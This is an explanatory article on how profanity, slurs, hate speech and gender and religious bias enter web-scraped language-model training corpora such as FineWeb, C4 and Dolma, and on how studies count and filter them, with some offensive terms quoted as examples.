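# Profanity, slurs and gender and religious bias in web-scraped training data for language models, and the security concerns developers have raised

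## How web pages become training data, and what counts as harmful in them

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of existing text, most of it from the web. Researchers call such a collection a web-scraped corpus. A program called a crawler copies the pages, other programs clean them, and people read only a tiny sample of the result. The pages include swearing, slurs, pornography and hate speech. They also describe women, men and religious groups in lopsided ways, often in civil language. Researchers have tried to measure how much of this material the corpora contain, how much of it filters remove, and whether the rest changes the models. Developers have published warnings about it, and security researchers have studied what happens when someone plants text where a crawler will pick it up.

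### From a web page to a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the public web since 2007 and gives the archive away. Its November 2026 release alone contains 2.2 billion pages, or 382 TiB (about 420 terabytes) of uncompressed content. The whole archive holds over 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but none that require a login, so much of social media is missing. The archive is also a skewed sample of the open web, because large crawls favour wikis, news sites and blogs and lean heavily towards English, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

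Suppose the crawler reaches a cookery blog with a menu bar, an advertisement, a list of ingredients and a paragraph in which the writer swears about a collapsed soufflé. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents each step in building FineWeb, a corpus from the AI company Hugging Face, so we can easily trace what would probably happen to the page there.

The pipeline compares the page's address with a blocklist of adult sites, and the blog passes. Text extraction then removes the page's code, the menu and the advertisement. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 86.48 TiB of raw pages in compressed form and only 5.85 TiB of extracted text. Penedo and colleagues ran their own extraction on the raw pages because Common Crawl's extracted text kept too many menus and stock phrases. Models trained on the text Penedo and colleagues extracted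 scored better.

A language classifier then scores how likely the page is to be English, and the pipeline keeps pages that score 0.65 or above, about 40% of documents. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) started from the remaining documents to build a multilingual sequel, *FineWeb2*, with a separate threshold for each language. Each threshold is one standard deviation below the median score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. A single threshold would have treated languages unequally, since classifiers give much higher confidence scores for some than for others.

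FineWeb filters pages mostly by the shape of their text. It removes a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if a tenth or more of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The last rule could remove a recipe blog page with a long ingredient list. The only step aimed at offensive material is a blocklist of adult sites, so swearing on a recipe blog would not get a page removed. C4, an older corpus, excluded every page that contained a word from a list of banned words, so a single listed swearword would have removed the whole page.

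Before applying those rules about lines, the pipeline removes duplicates, since the web is full of mirrors and reposts. FineWeb's method, MinHash, breaks a page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any one group. If two pages have a share *s* of their five-word runs in common, the chance that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. The pipeline keeps one page, picked at random, from each cluster of duplicates.

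Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, which deleted as much as 90% of the text from the oldest crawls. In a 2013 crawl they examined, the remaining tenth was worse than the deleted text, with more advertisements and strings of keywords, so they settled on removing duplicates only within each crawl. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter the corpus many times, and its contents then count many times in training.

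FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) after the first filters, 20 trillion after duplicates were removed, and 15 trillion after the remaining filters. Other pipelines remove far more. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that C4 kept 156 billion, or 11%, of the 1.4 trillion tokens in the English pages of its source crawl. Two corpora from the same archive can therefore differ greatly in content, so a figure for one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

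### The corpora that researchers study

Seven corpora account for most of the research.

- OpenWebText (2019) is Gokaslan and Cohen's public imitation of the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2. It consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times: 8.65 million texts and about 8.7 billion words, by the count in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020).
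- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (2019), comes from Google researchers, who introduced it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). It is one crawl, from April 2019, cut down to 365 million documents and about 750 GB.
- The Pile (2020) is the work of the research group EleutherAI. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, combined 22 sources into 825 GiB of text. Common Crawl pages make up only 18% of the mix, alongside medical papers, books, code, court opinions and film subtitles.
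- RedPajama (2023) is from the company Together Computer. Its first version imitates the training data of Meta's LLaMA, at 1.2 trillion tokens. The second offers some 30 trillion tokens of web text, which *RedPajama* (2024) describes as raw and unfiltered, with quality scores attached so that users can do their own filtering.
- Dolma (2024) is from the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, a non-profit. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, drew about four fifths of its three trillion tokens from Common Crawl and added code, papers, books, Wikipedia and 89 billion tokens of Reddit posts. A successor, Dolma 3, has 5.9 trillion tokens, and Ai2 (2025) used it to train its Olmo 3 models.
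- FineWeb (2024), from Hugging Face, has 15 trillion tokens. Its offshoot FineWeb-Edu keeps the 1.3 trillion that a classifier rated as educational.
- FineWeb2 (2025), from Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, covers over 1,000 languages in 5 billion documents and 20 terabytes.

These sizes are approximate. Different groups count 156, 172 or 175 billion tokens in C4 because each splits words differently.

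Several of the seven datasets were still in regular use in 2026. *SwaFlow* (November 2026) trains its models on Dolma 3, with about 76% of the mix from Common Crawl. *OPEN-1B* (2026) and *UltraBERT* (2026) use FineWeb-Edu, and *UltraX* (2026) uses both FineWeb and the second RedPajama. SlimPajama, a cleaned-up version of the first RedPajama, makes up a quarter of the mix in *AutoIndexer* (2026). Theoretical work such as *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) still uses OpenWebText as a small, convenient corpus, and Hugging Face still maintains FineWeb2. The Pile has gone offline, and EleutherAI has replaced it with the Common Pile, which contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. C4 was still common in training mixes in 2024, but it matters here mainly because so many audits have examined it.

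Soldaini and colleagues note that the companies behind GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, in some cases not even its size. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. Some earlier models are better documented. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists GPT-3, T5, BLOOM and Falcon among those trained on filtered Common Crawl text. Anyone who applies findings from open corpora to a current commercial model is assuming that its developer started with similar web pages and filtered them in a similar way. The first assumption seems fairly safe because developers crawl the same public web, but the second is much less so.

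### Profanity, slurs, hate speech and bias

Studies of offensive text often don't distinguish between four things. Profanity is swearing and obscene language, whether or not it is aimed at anyone. A slur is a word that insults people for belonging to a group. Hate speech is text that attacks or degrades people for belonging to a group, whatever words it uses. Bias in portrayal is a lopsided pattern in the jobs, traits and events that writers associate with a group.

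Profanity, slurs, hate speech and bias can easily appear without one another. "Holy shit, you passed, I'm so damn proud of you" contains profanity but is friendly. A history article that reproduces a 1942 headline about "Japs" contains a slur, quoted to explain wartime propaganda. "People of that religion do not belong here and should be made to leave" is hate speech, though each word in it is ordinary. A courteous travel page that suggests avoiding the streets around the mosque on Fridays "in case of trouble" contains no swearing or slurs, and many readers would not call it hateful, but it shows religious bias by associating a religion with violence.

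Hate speech and bias are the hardest categories to separate, since a hateful sentence is also a hostile portrayal. But bias is mostly a property of a whole corpus. If a corpus hardly ever mentions a religion except in news reports about bombers, the corpus is biased even if every report is accurate and fair. Dodge and colleagues measured this kind of bias in C4 by counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of those words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7% near "Arab". There was no gap in C4's articles from Al Jazeera.

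These differences affect what each tool can find. A list of banned words may well catch the congratulations and the history article, but it will miss the demand for expulsion and the travel page. Many studies instead use a classifier, a program that learns from human-labelled examples to score a text's toxicity. Researchers use "toxicity" to mean rude, hateful, threatening or obscene writing. Soldaini and colleagues caution that its definition varies with the task and that annotators' beliefs affect what they mark. For Dolma, they trained two classifiers on the same collection of labelled comments, one for "hate" and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. If a study reports only one toxicity figure, it could reflect mostly swearing or mostly hatred.

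### How a pattern in the text can reappear in the output

The soufflé paragraph reaches the model in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. A base model is a model that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

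The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In an invented example, the word after "the nurse said that" is "she" nine times out of ten and "he" once. A model that gives "she" the probability *q* and "he" the probability 1 − *q* has an average penalty of −0.9 log *q* − 0.1 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.9. The model therefore scores best by reproducing the imbalance, even if no page claims that nurses are women. The same arithmetic applies to the name of a religion and the words that tend to follow it.

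Real models do not copy frequencies this neatly, because they generalise across contexts and their output depends on the prompt. Swearing on the web mostly follows other informal writing, so a model is unlikely to swear in reply to a formal question. Finding something in a corpus is only a reason to expect it in the output under some prompts.

After pretraining, developers show the model examples of requests with good answers, then train it on human judgements about which of two answers is better. This uses far less text than pretraining. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in this later training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The judgements can also come from few people. Ziems and colleagues mention that Peking University hired 28 annotators for one widely used set of safety preferences.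 A base model that would have completed an insult may politely decline after such training, but the association behind the insult may remain. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mainly changes how the model presents it. If that is right, an unusual prompt could still bring out the old pattern.

### What each kind of study can show

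Counts of offensive words or flagged pages estimate how much of this material a corpus contains, within the error of the counting tool. Studies of word association record which words appear near "woman" or "Muslim" to show how a corpus portrays a group. Audits of filters compare the text a filter removed with the text it kept to find the harmful pages it missed and the harmless ones it removed.

To find out whether harmful text in training data changes a model, researchers have to alter the data, retrain the model and compare the results. These experiments provide the best evidence on cause, but they are expensive, so the models are usually small. Tests of released models come closer to what users encounter, but they cannot separate the effect of pretraining data from that of everything the developer did afterwards. Developers' statements are evidence of what they knew about their data and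 chose to disclose. Security experiments, in which researchers act as attackers, show what a determined adversary could do with scraped data, which may be quite different from what ordinary web text does.

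## Counts of profanity, slurs and hate speech

Web-scraped corpora can contain hundreds of millions of pages, too many for people to read, so every count of offensive text in them comes from a program. Published figures for English web text range from 0.01% of documents to almost 18%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a hit, how many hits they required before flagging a page, and how long the pages were.

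### How a program scores a page

The simplest tool is a word list. A program flags a page if it contains enough words or short phrases from the list, which may mean one match or ten. Lists are fast, and anyone can check why a page was flagged, but they don't account for context.

A toxicity classifier instead learns from labelled examples. Older classifiers mostly add up evidence from individual words and phrases, while newer ones use small language models that take the surrounding words into account. Both kinds usually output a number between 0 and 1, and the researcher picks the threshold above which a text counts as toxic.

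Two measures describe how well such a tool works. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the tool flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

For most of the past decade, the standard toxicity classifier was the Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. Its annotators had looser instructions and could mark a comment as toxic if it was only rude, or only likely to drive people away.

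A Perspective score of 0.8 expresses the model's confidence that a text is toxic, not a prediction that 80% of readers would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a test set in which half the comments were toxic, so that confidence applies to text with the same proportion of toxic comments. The service also reads only the first 501 characters it receives, so a researcher who submits a whole web page gets a score for its opening lines. Hartmann and colleagues note that the published documentation does not mention this limit.

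Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts, a popular collection of about 100,000 sentence openings, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close after December 31, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun the studies that relied on Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference.

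### Hate and pornography in a sample of Common Crawl

Later papers most readily cite an early count from Luccioni and Viviano's *What's in the Box?* (2021). They took a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's November/December 2020 release. Filtering by language left 5.8 million pages, about 115 GB of text, and they ran three hate speech detectors over all of it.

- A list of terms from Hatebase, a database of hateful vocabulary, flagged 6.38% of pages when they required at least three matches.
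- HateSonar, a statistical classifier that learned from web forums and Twitter, flagged 4.02%.
- DELIMIT, a neural classifier that learned from social media posts, flagged 5.24%.

The three detectors gave similar totals but flagged different kinds of content, so the totals are weak evidence that the true figure is around 5%. In the samples of flagged pages that Luccioni and Viviano read, the list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. The study gives no precision or recall for any of the detectors on web pages, which differ a lot from the short posts that the classifiers were trained on.

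The word list flagged 17.78% of pages when the threshold was one hate term, 6.38% when it was three, and 1.16% when it was ten. The choice of threshold therefore changed the result by a factor of about 15.

Sexual content was easier to identify. The study used a list of terms from adult websites and found at least one on 2.36% of pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%. Nearly a third of the pages with any sexual term had at least ten, compared with about one in 15 for hate terms. Pornographic sites repeat the same terms many times, while a single match with a hate list is often a quotation or a word with an innocent use.

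Luccioni and Viviano also tested a popular quality filter, which scores each web page by how well a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, predicts it. They sorted the pages into three equal groups by this score. Pages with three or more sexual terms made up 0.42% of the best third and 3.11% of the worst, so the filter would remove much of the pornography. The rates of hate speech differed much less. The list flagged 6.19% of the best third and 8.26% of the worst, HateSonar flagged 3.47% and 5.09%, and DELIMIT flagged 5.77% and 5.66%. This is probably because hateful text can be written in complete, well-punctuated sentences and so resemble an encyclopedia more than pornographic spam does.

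### One bad sentence in a long document

A page is an awkward unit to count because a longer page has more chances to contain something offensive. "The Pile" (2020) avoided this problem by scoring individual words and sentences with a profanity classifier trained on several word lists and labelled Wikipedia comments. The dataset as a whole had a smaller share of profane words than its Common Crawl portion, as did most of its other components.

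The classifier judged single words without context and was built for English. It flagged every instance of the German article "die" as profane, so The Pile counts only English sentences and describes the result as only a proxy for profanity.

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) again counted whole documents. They applied the same two tools to ten corpora, which makes their figures unusually easy to compare. One tool was a word list with two offensive categories, one for terms that refer to minority groups and one for other offensive words. The other was a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. They ran the classifier on each sentence and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged at least one sentence in it.

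The table gives their results for seven of the corpora. OSCAR is another corpus made from Common Crawl, peS2o contains scientific papers, and LAION-2B-en contains short image captions from web pages. The last column is the sum of the counts for the two offensive categories.

| Corpus | Median length in tokens | Documents flagged by word list | Documents flagged by classifier | Listed offensive terms per million tokens |
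|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 634 | 13.8% | 16.47% | 477 |
| C4 | 227 | 0.01% | 5.75% | 1 |
| OSCAR | 423 | 8.97% | 9.58% | 514 |
| The Pile | 361 | 7.67% | 8.27% | 312 |
| RedPajama | 514 | 7.88% | 10.3% | 291 |
| peS2o | 4,582 | 17.0% | 9.56% | 136 |
| LAION-2B-en | 10 | 0.89% | 1.09% | 946 |

It seems strange that C4 has almost no offensive text by one measure but a typical amount by the other, and that the corpus that ranks worst by word list is a collection of scientific papers.

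C4's figure is 0.01% because Google's researchers had already filtered it with a banned-word list. Searching the filtered text with a similar list mostly finds words that Google's list lacked. Elazar and colleagues found 47 uses of general offensive words in C4's 154 billion tokens, compared with 3.55 million in OpenWebText, which is about a twentieth of the size. C4 still contained 158,000 uses of offensive terms for minority groups, presumably because many of those terms were not on Google's list.

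The classifier does not need a listed word to flag a sentence, so it can also catch hostile sentences made of ordinary words. Such sentences probably account for some of the 5.75%. The rest are false alarms, which add up quickly when one sentence is enough to flag a document.

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of clean sentences and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags no sentence in a clean 30-sentence document is 0.995³⁰, or about 86%. If one flagged sentence is enough to flag a document, the classifier wrongly flags about 14% of these documents.

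A C4 document of median length has about 11 sentences. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean sentences, it would flag about 5% of clean documents of that length, which is nearly all of the 5.75% it flagged in C4. The real error rate could be much lower, and it clearly varies with the kind of text. A typical paper in peS2o has about 200 sentences, so an error rate of 0.5% would flag 63% of clean papers, but the classifier flagged only 9.56%. Its error rate on scientific prose can therefore hardly be above 0.05% per sentence. Elazar and colleagues give no error rate for the classifier, so it is unclear how much of C4's 5.75% was flagged correctly.

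Length also explains why the word list flagged so many of the scientific papers. The median peS2o document is 20 times as long as the median C4 document, and a single match is enough to flag a document. Per million tokens, peS2o has less than a third as many offensive terms as OpenWebText. Some of the matches may also be technical terms, or slurs that researchers quote in order to study them. The image captions have the highest rate of offensive terms in the table, but fewer than 1% of them are flagged because half are no longer than ten tokens.

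Models learn from tokens, so the rate per token is a better guide to how much offensive language a model is trained on. Developers can use the share of documents that contain it to work out how many documents a filter would delete.

### Languages other than English

Far fewer counts exist for languages other than English, and the tools used to produce them tend to be worse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on moderation across languages and finds that systems work substantially better in English, the language that dominates their training data. Researchers worked with native speakers to build hate speech datasets in 15 African languages and found that performance depended heavily on the language. Most safety tests leave out text that mixes languages, such as the blend of Hindi and English common online.

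A toxicity classifier that works poorly in a language can make text in that language look cleaner than it is. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The error can also go the other way, since Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Differences in Perspective scores between the Hindi, German and English web would therefore partly reflect the tool's errors.

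In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy tried to get around the limits of small samples by building a search index of a version of FineWeb2. This version had been filtered for SwissAI, a Swiss project to develop a language model. The index covers all of its German, French, Italian and Swiss German text, about 1.5 terabytes, and most searches take well under a second. The researchers searched it for terms from Weaponized Word, a collection of slurs, insults and other discriminatory language.

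An exact-phrase search for offensive terms returned an average of 7,590 pages per term in German, 7,607 in French, 5,887 in Italian and 21 in Swiss German. These averages do not measure the share of pages that contain an offensive term, and a page with five of the terms counts five times.

The averages for the three large languages are probably also far too low, because the index runs on Elasticsearch, a search program that by default stops counting at 10,000 matches. No average for any type of search in any language exceeded 10,000. The loosest type of search matches any page that contains at least one word of a phrase, and one of the phrases is "halt die Fresse" (roughly "shut your face"). Nearly every German page contains "die", so a loose search for this phrase should match a very large number of pages, yet the average for loose searches in German was 7,755.

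The cap matters much less for the Swiss German text because the text is small, and the type of search made a large difference there. Searches found an average of 15 pages per term for exact words, 21 for exact phrases, 210 for any word of the phrase, and 520 when they also allowed for misspellings.

Reading the matching pages is a useful check on the counts. The top results for "halt die Fresse" include a parody encyclopedia, a website that collects sayings, a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it, and pages of jumbled text that repeat the phrase. In a separate English index, Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for "transtrenders", an insult that accuses people of only pretending to be transgender. Two of the top five pages were articles arguing against the term. Another belonged to an investment firm called Transtrend, which matched because the program had reduced the search term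 to its stem.

*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* put adult content at 68.72% of the Chinese part of Common Crawl's February 2026 release. The share has risen and fallen since 2021, when it was 24.73%. It was 55.86% in 2023 and 28.01% in 2024. Among open Chinese corpora, adult content, gambling, spam and similar material made up 83.38% of OSCAR's Chinese text but only 0.50% of WuDao, which was cleaned more strictly.

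The audit's percentages are shares of character strings, not of pages. It sampled each corpus, found strings of characters that often occur together, and used a language model with web search results to categorize them. The percentages include only strings of at least three Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, so ordinary prose contributes relatively little to the total, while pornographic spam contributes a lot because it repeats long stock phrases. The audit's figure for the Chinese part of mC4, the multilingual version of C4, was 25.41%, most of it gambling. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) estimated that only 2–3% of mC4's Chinese content was polluted. The different units probably account for much of this gap.

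The Chinese results still show that word lists go out of date quickly, a weakness in any language. Only about 20% of the combined adult-content vocabulary from two consecutive years appeared in both. Some terms are also harmless in isolation. For example, the Chinese for "Philippines" followed by a phrase that can mean "apply for a PhD" is the name of an online gambling brand. The audit did not measure hate speech, because that usually depends on the context of a whole sentence.

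### Text that promotes harm and text that discusses it

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, centres on a distinction that none of the counts so far makes, between pages that promote hatred and pages that report on it. It labels a page "toxic" if the page promotes or encourages harm, "topical" if it discusses a harmful subject neutrally, and "safe" if it has nothing to do with one. A recruitment page for a violent movement would be toxic, and an encyclopedia article about race riots would be topical. The study applies these labels to five kinds of harm, including hate and violence, sexual content, and "ideological harm", which covers misinformation and political radicalisation.

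The Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP) is a long prompt, with guidelines and worked examples, that instructs OpenAI's GPT-4o to label web pages in bulk. It was used to label three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The table shows the share of pages labelled toxic, along with TTP's precision and recall on a separate test. A page can fall under several harms, so the rows do not add up to the totals.

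| Harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb | Precision of TTP | Recall of TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Any toxic content | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

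In C4 and FineWeb, the two filtered corpora, pages that discuss harmful subjects were more common than pages that promote harm. Pages that discuss harmful subjects made up 3.4% of Common Crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues attribute the higher shares in C4 and FineWeb to their mix of pages, which includes relatively more news, health and legal material and fewer shopping sites.

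The imbalance is especially large for hate and violence, where 3.5% of FineWeb's pages are topical and only 0.3% are toxic. If TTP misclassified just one in 20 of those topical pages as toxic, the errors would account for more than half of the 0.3%. Mendu and colleagues attribute TTP's weak results on hate mainly to this kind of error, on pages that report someone else's hateful statement without endorsing it.

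They found sexual content on 2.2% of Common Crawl pages, which is consistent with Luccioni and Viviano's older figures of 1.36% when three listed terms were required and 2.36% when one was. For hate, they found 0.2%, while Luccioni and Viviano found 4–6%. Correcting for TTP's low recall would raise its figure only to about 0.3%, and adding all the topical pages gives 1.4%. The studies used different releases of Common Crawl, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A better explanation is that the older detectors reacted to hostile or sexual vocabulary in general, and so flagged many pages that do not promote hatred.

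The precision and recall figures come from a careful but small test. Mendu and colleagues started with a million Common Crawl pages, used a deliberately broad prompt to find about 50,000 that might be harmful, and selected 491 pages to cover every kind of harm, with some unrelated pages for variety. Two experts labelled each page independently. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

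They also tried other tools on the same pages. Perspective had a precision of 0.80 but a recall of only 0.51, even though they split each page into 500-character pieces and kept the highest score. TTP worked poorly with language models other than GPT-4o, for which they had tuned the prompt. Its recall fell from 0.79 to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B and 0.03 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. A researcher who reuses the prompt with a different model therefore can't assume it will be as accurate.

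GPT-4o is too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so Mendu and colleagues used TTP's labels to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier that processes up to 1,024 tokens of a page. Its overall precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.81, but for hate and violence, precision was only 0.59 and recall 0.44. These figures measure agreement with TTP, which also makes mistakes. If TTP finds 61% of the hateful pages that people identify, and HarmFormer finds 44% of the ones TTP finds, HarmFormer may catch little more than a quarter of the hateful pages in a corpus.

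On a public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, TTP's recall rose to 0.91 but its precision dropped to 0.72, which shows how much these scores depend on the test. HarmFormer scored 0.64 for precision and 0.84 for recall on the same set. TTP and HarmFormer both did better overall than Perspective and Meta's Llama Guard 3.

### What a headline percentage can mean

TTP's precision of 0.87 was measured on test pages of which about a third were toxic. Only a few percent of ordinary web pages are toxic, so the figure can't be applied to the web. When toxic pages are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

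If 200 of 10,000 web pages (2%) are toxic, a tool with TTP's recall of 79% would flag 158 of them and miss 42. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the 9,800 clean pages, or 196, it would flag 354 pages in total (3.54%), of which only about 45% are toxic. Reporting that 3.54% as the share of toxic pages would overstate the true share by more than three quarters.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the true share of toxic pages from the share flagged. The true share is (*f* − *e*) / (*r* − *e*), where *f* is the share of pages flagged, *r* is the recall and *e* is the share of clean pages wrongly flagged. TTP flagged 2.1% of pages in C4. If it never flags a clean page, the true share is about 2.7%, because it misses some toxic pages. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean pages, the true share is 1.4%, and if it wrongly flags 2%, the true share is 0.1%.

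False alarms also affect comparisons between corpora. If there were none, Common Crawl's share of toxic pages would be about twice C4's. If the false alarm rate were 2% in both, Common Crawl's share would be about 20 times C4's. The rate is probably higher in C4 and FineWeb, because they contain more of the topical pages that confuse TTP, so their toxicity may be overstated relative to Common Crawl's.

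TTP's false alarm rate on the web is hard to measure. The test results imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% or 6% of the non-toxic test pages. Its rate on the web must be lower, because it flagged at most 4.1% of all pages there. This is as expected, since many of the test pages were difficult cases and most web pages are not. A researcher could estimate precision by having people check a random sample of flagged pages. Recall is harder to estimate, because if 0.3% of pages promote hatred, a random sample of 1,000 pages will contain only about three of them.

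A headline percentage is therefore best read as the share of pages, sentences or tokens that one tool scored above one threshold. Percentages for different corpora can be compared if the tool, the unit and the typical document length are the same. A percentage estimates the amount of harmful text only if someone has also measured the tool's errors on similar text. By that standard, the evidence that roughly 1–2% of unfiltered English Common Crawl pages are sexually explicit is fairly good, since two very different methods agree. The share of pages that actively promote hate speech is probably well below 1%, and the higher figures mostly describe pages with hostile vocabulary.

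Papers that cite these figures tend to omit these qualifications. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite Luccioni and Viviano for the finding that 2–6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech. In the original paper, three detectors flagged 4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38% of pages.

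## How the text portrays women, men and religious groups

Biased portrayals often contain no offensive words, so researchers measure this bias through co-occurrence. They choose terms that refer to a group, such as "she" or "Muslim", and count the other words that appear in the same sentence or document as those terms.

### Words that appear with "he" and "she"

Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on The Pile. For each word, they subtracted the rate at which it shares a sentence with "she" from the rate at which it shares one with "he", then multiplied the difference by the square root of the word's frequency. A positive score means the word is more closely associated with "he".

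Suppose "military" occurs 10,000 times, 12% of the time in a sentence with "he" and 3% in a sentence with "she". Its score is 0.09 × √10,000, or 9. If "bellicose" occurs 100 times, 30% of the time with "he" and 2% with "she", its score is 0.28 × √100, or 2.8. The common word ranks higher even though the rare word is more lopsided. This weighting reduces the effect of chance, since a handful of sentences can make a rare word look very biased, but it also fills the top of the ranking with everyday words.

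Other researchers use a ratio. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines German text written by models, divides a word's probability in text about women by its probability in text about men, then takes the logarithm of the result. In the invented example, the larger rate is 4 times the smaller one for "military" and 15 times for "bellicose", so ranking by ratio would put the rare word first. Two reasonable methods can therefore give quite different lists of the "most biased" words in the same corpus.

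In The Pile, the 15 adjectives and adverbs most strongly associated with "he" rather than "she" include "military", "political", "federal", "criminal", "guilty" and "great". Those most strongly associated with "she" include "little", "married", "sexual", "happy", "young", "emotional" and "worried". This looks like a familiar stereotype that links men to public life and women to relationships, bodies and feelings.

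Some of the words probably lean towards "he" because of where the text came from. "Federal", "guilty" and "criminal" are common in court opinions, which make up about 6% of The Pile, and most of the defendants in them are presumably men. "Offensive" also leans towards "he", perhaps because American football reports use it for attacking players.

Gao and colleagues also averaged the sentiment of the words around each pronoun, meaning how positive or negative they are, and found no significant difference between men and women. A sentiment average can easily miss a stereotype. "Military" and "married", for example, are both fairly neutral, so the average changes little whichever pronoun each appears with.

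Pronouns are also an imperfect stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues left out "they" because they would have had to separate its singular and plural uses, so their results omit anyone a text calls "they". The results also omit sentences that refer to a woman only by her name or job title. "He" can include people who are not men. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, an older study posted online in 2025, measured which everyday actions lean masculine or feminine. In a corpus of British web pages, phrases containing "do" leaned strongly masculine, presumably because many writers used "he" for people in general. The study ran the same test on Twitter posts, and neither the ten most masculine nor the ten most feminine actions overlapped with those from the web pages.

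### Women and men at work

Word counts for occupations are easier to interpret because they can be compared with employment statistics. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues searched Dolma for 220 occupations and sampled 100,000 documents for each. They counted words for women and men in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Words for women outnumbered words for men in only 28 of the 220 occupations. Homemaker had the highest share of words for women, at 84.8%.

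Thaler and colleagues scored each occupation by how far its split between male and female words was from even. An occupation with 80% male words and 20% female words scores 0.30, because each share is 30 percentage points from half. The average score was 0.25, or a 75 to 25 split. Construction and extraction scored 0.37, computing and mathematics 0.32, and management 0.30. Healthcare support scored 0.01 and cleaning 0.02.

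The text can portray an occupation inaccurately even when the score is low. Women do most healthcare support work in the United States, so an even split between female and male words under-represents them. For most occupations, the share of female words in Dolma is smaller than the share of women in the real workforce.

This is partly because web text mentions women less often than men. Penedo and colleagues found that "man" appears much more often than "woman" in a random sample of 10 billion tokens from FineWeb. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to a study that Thaler and colleagues cite.

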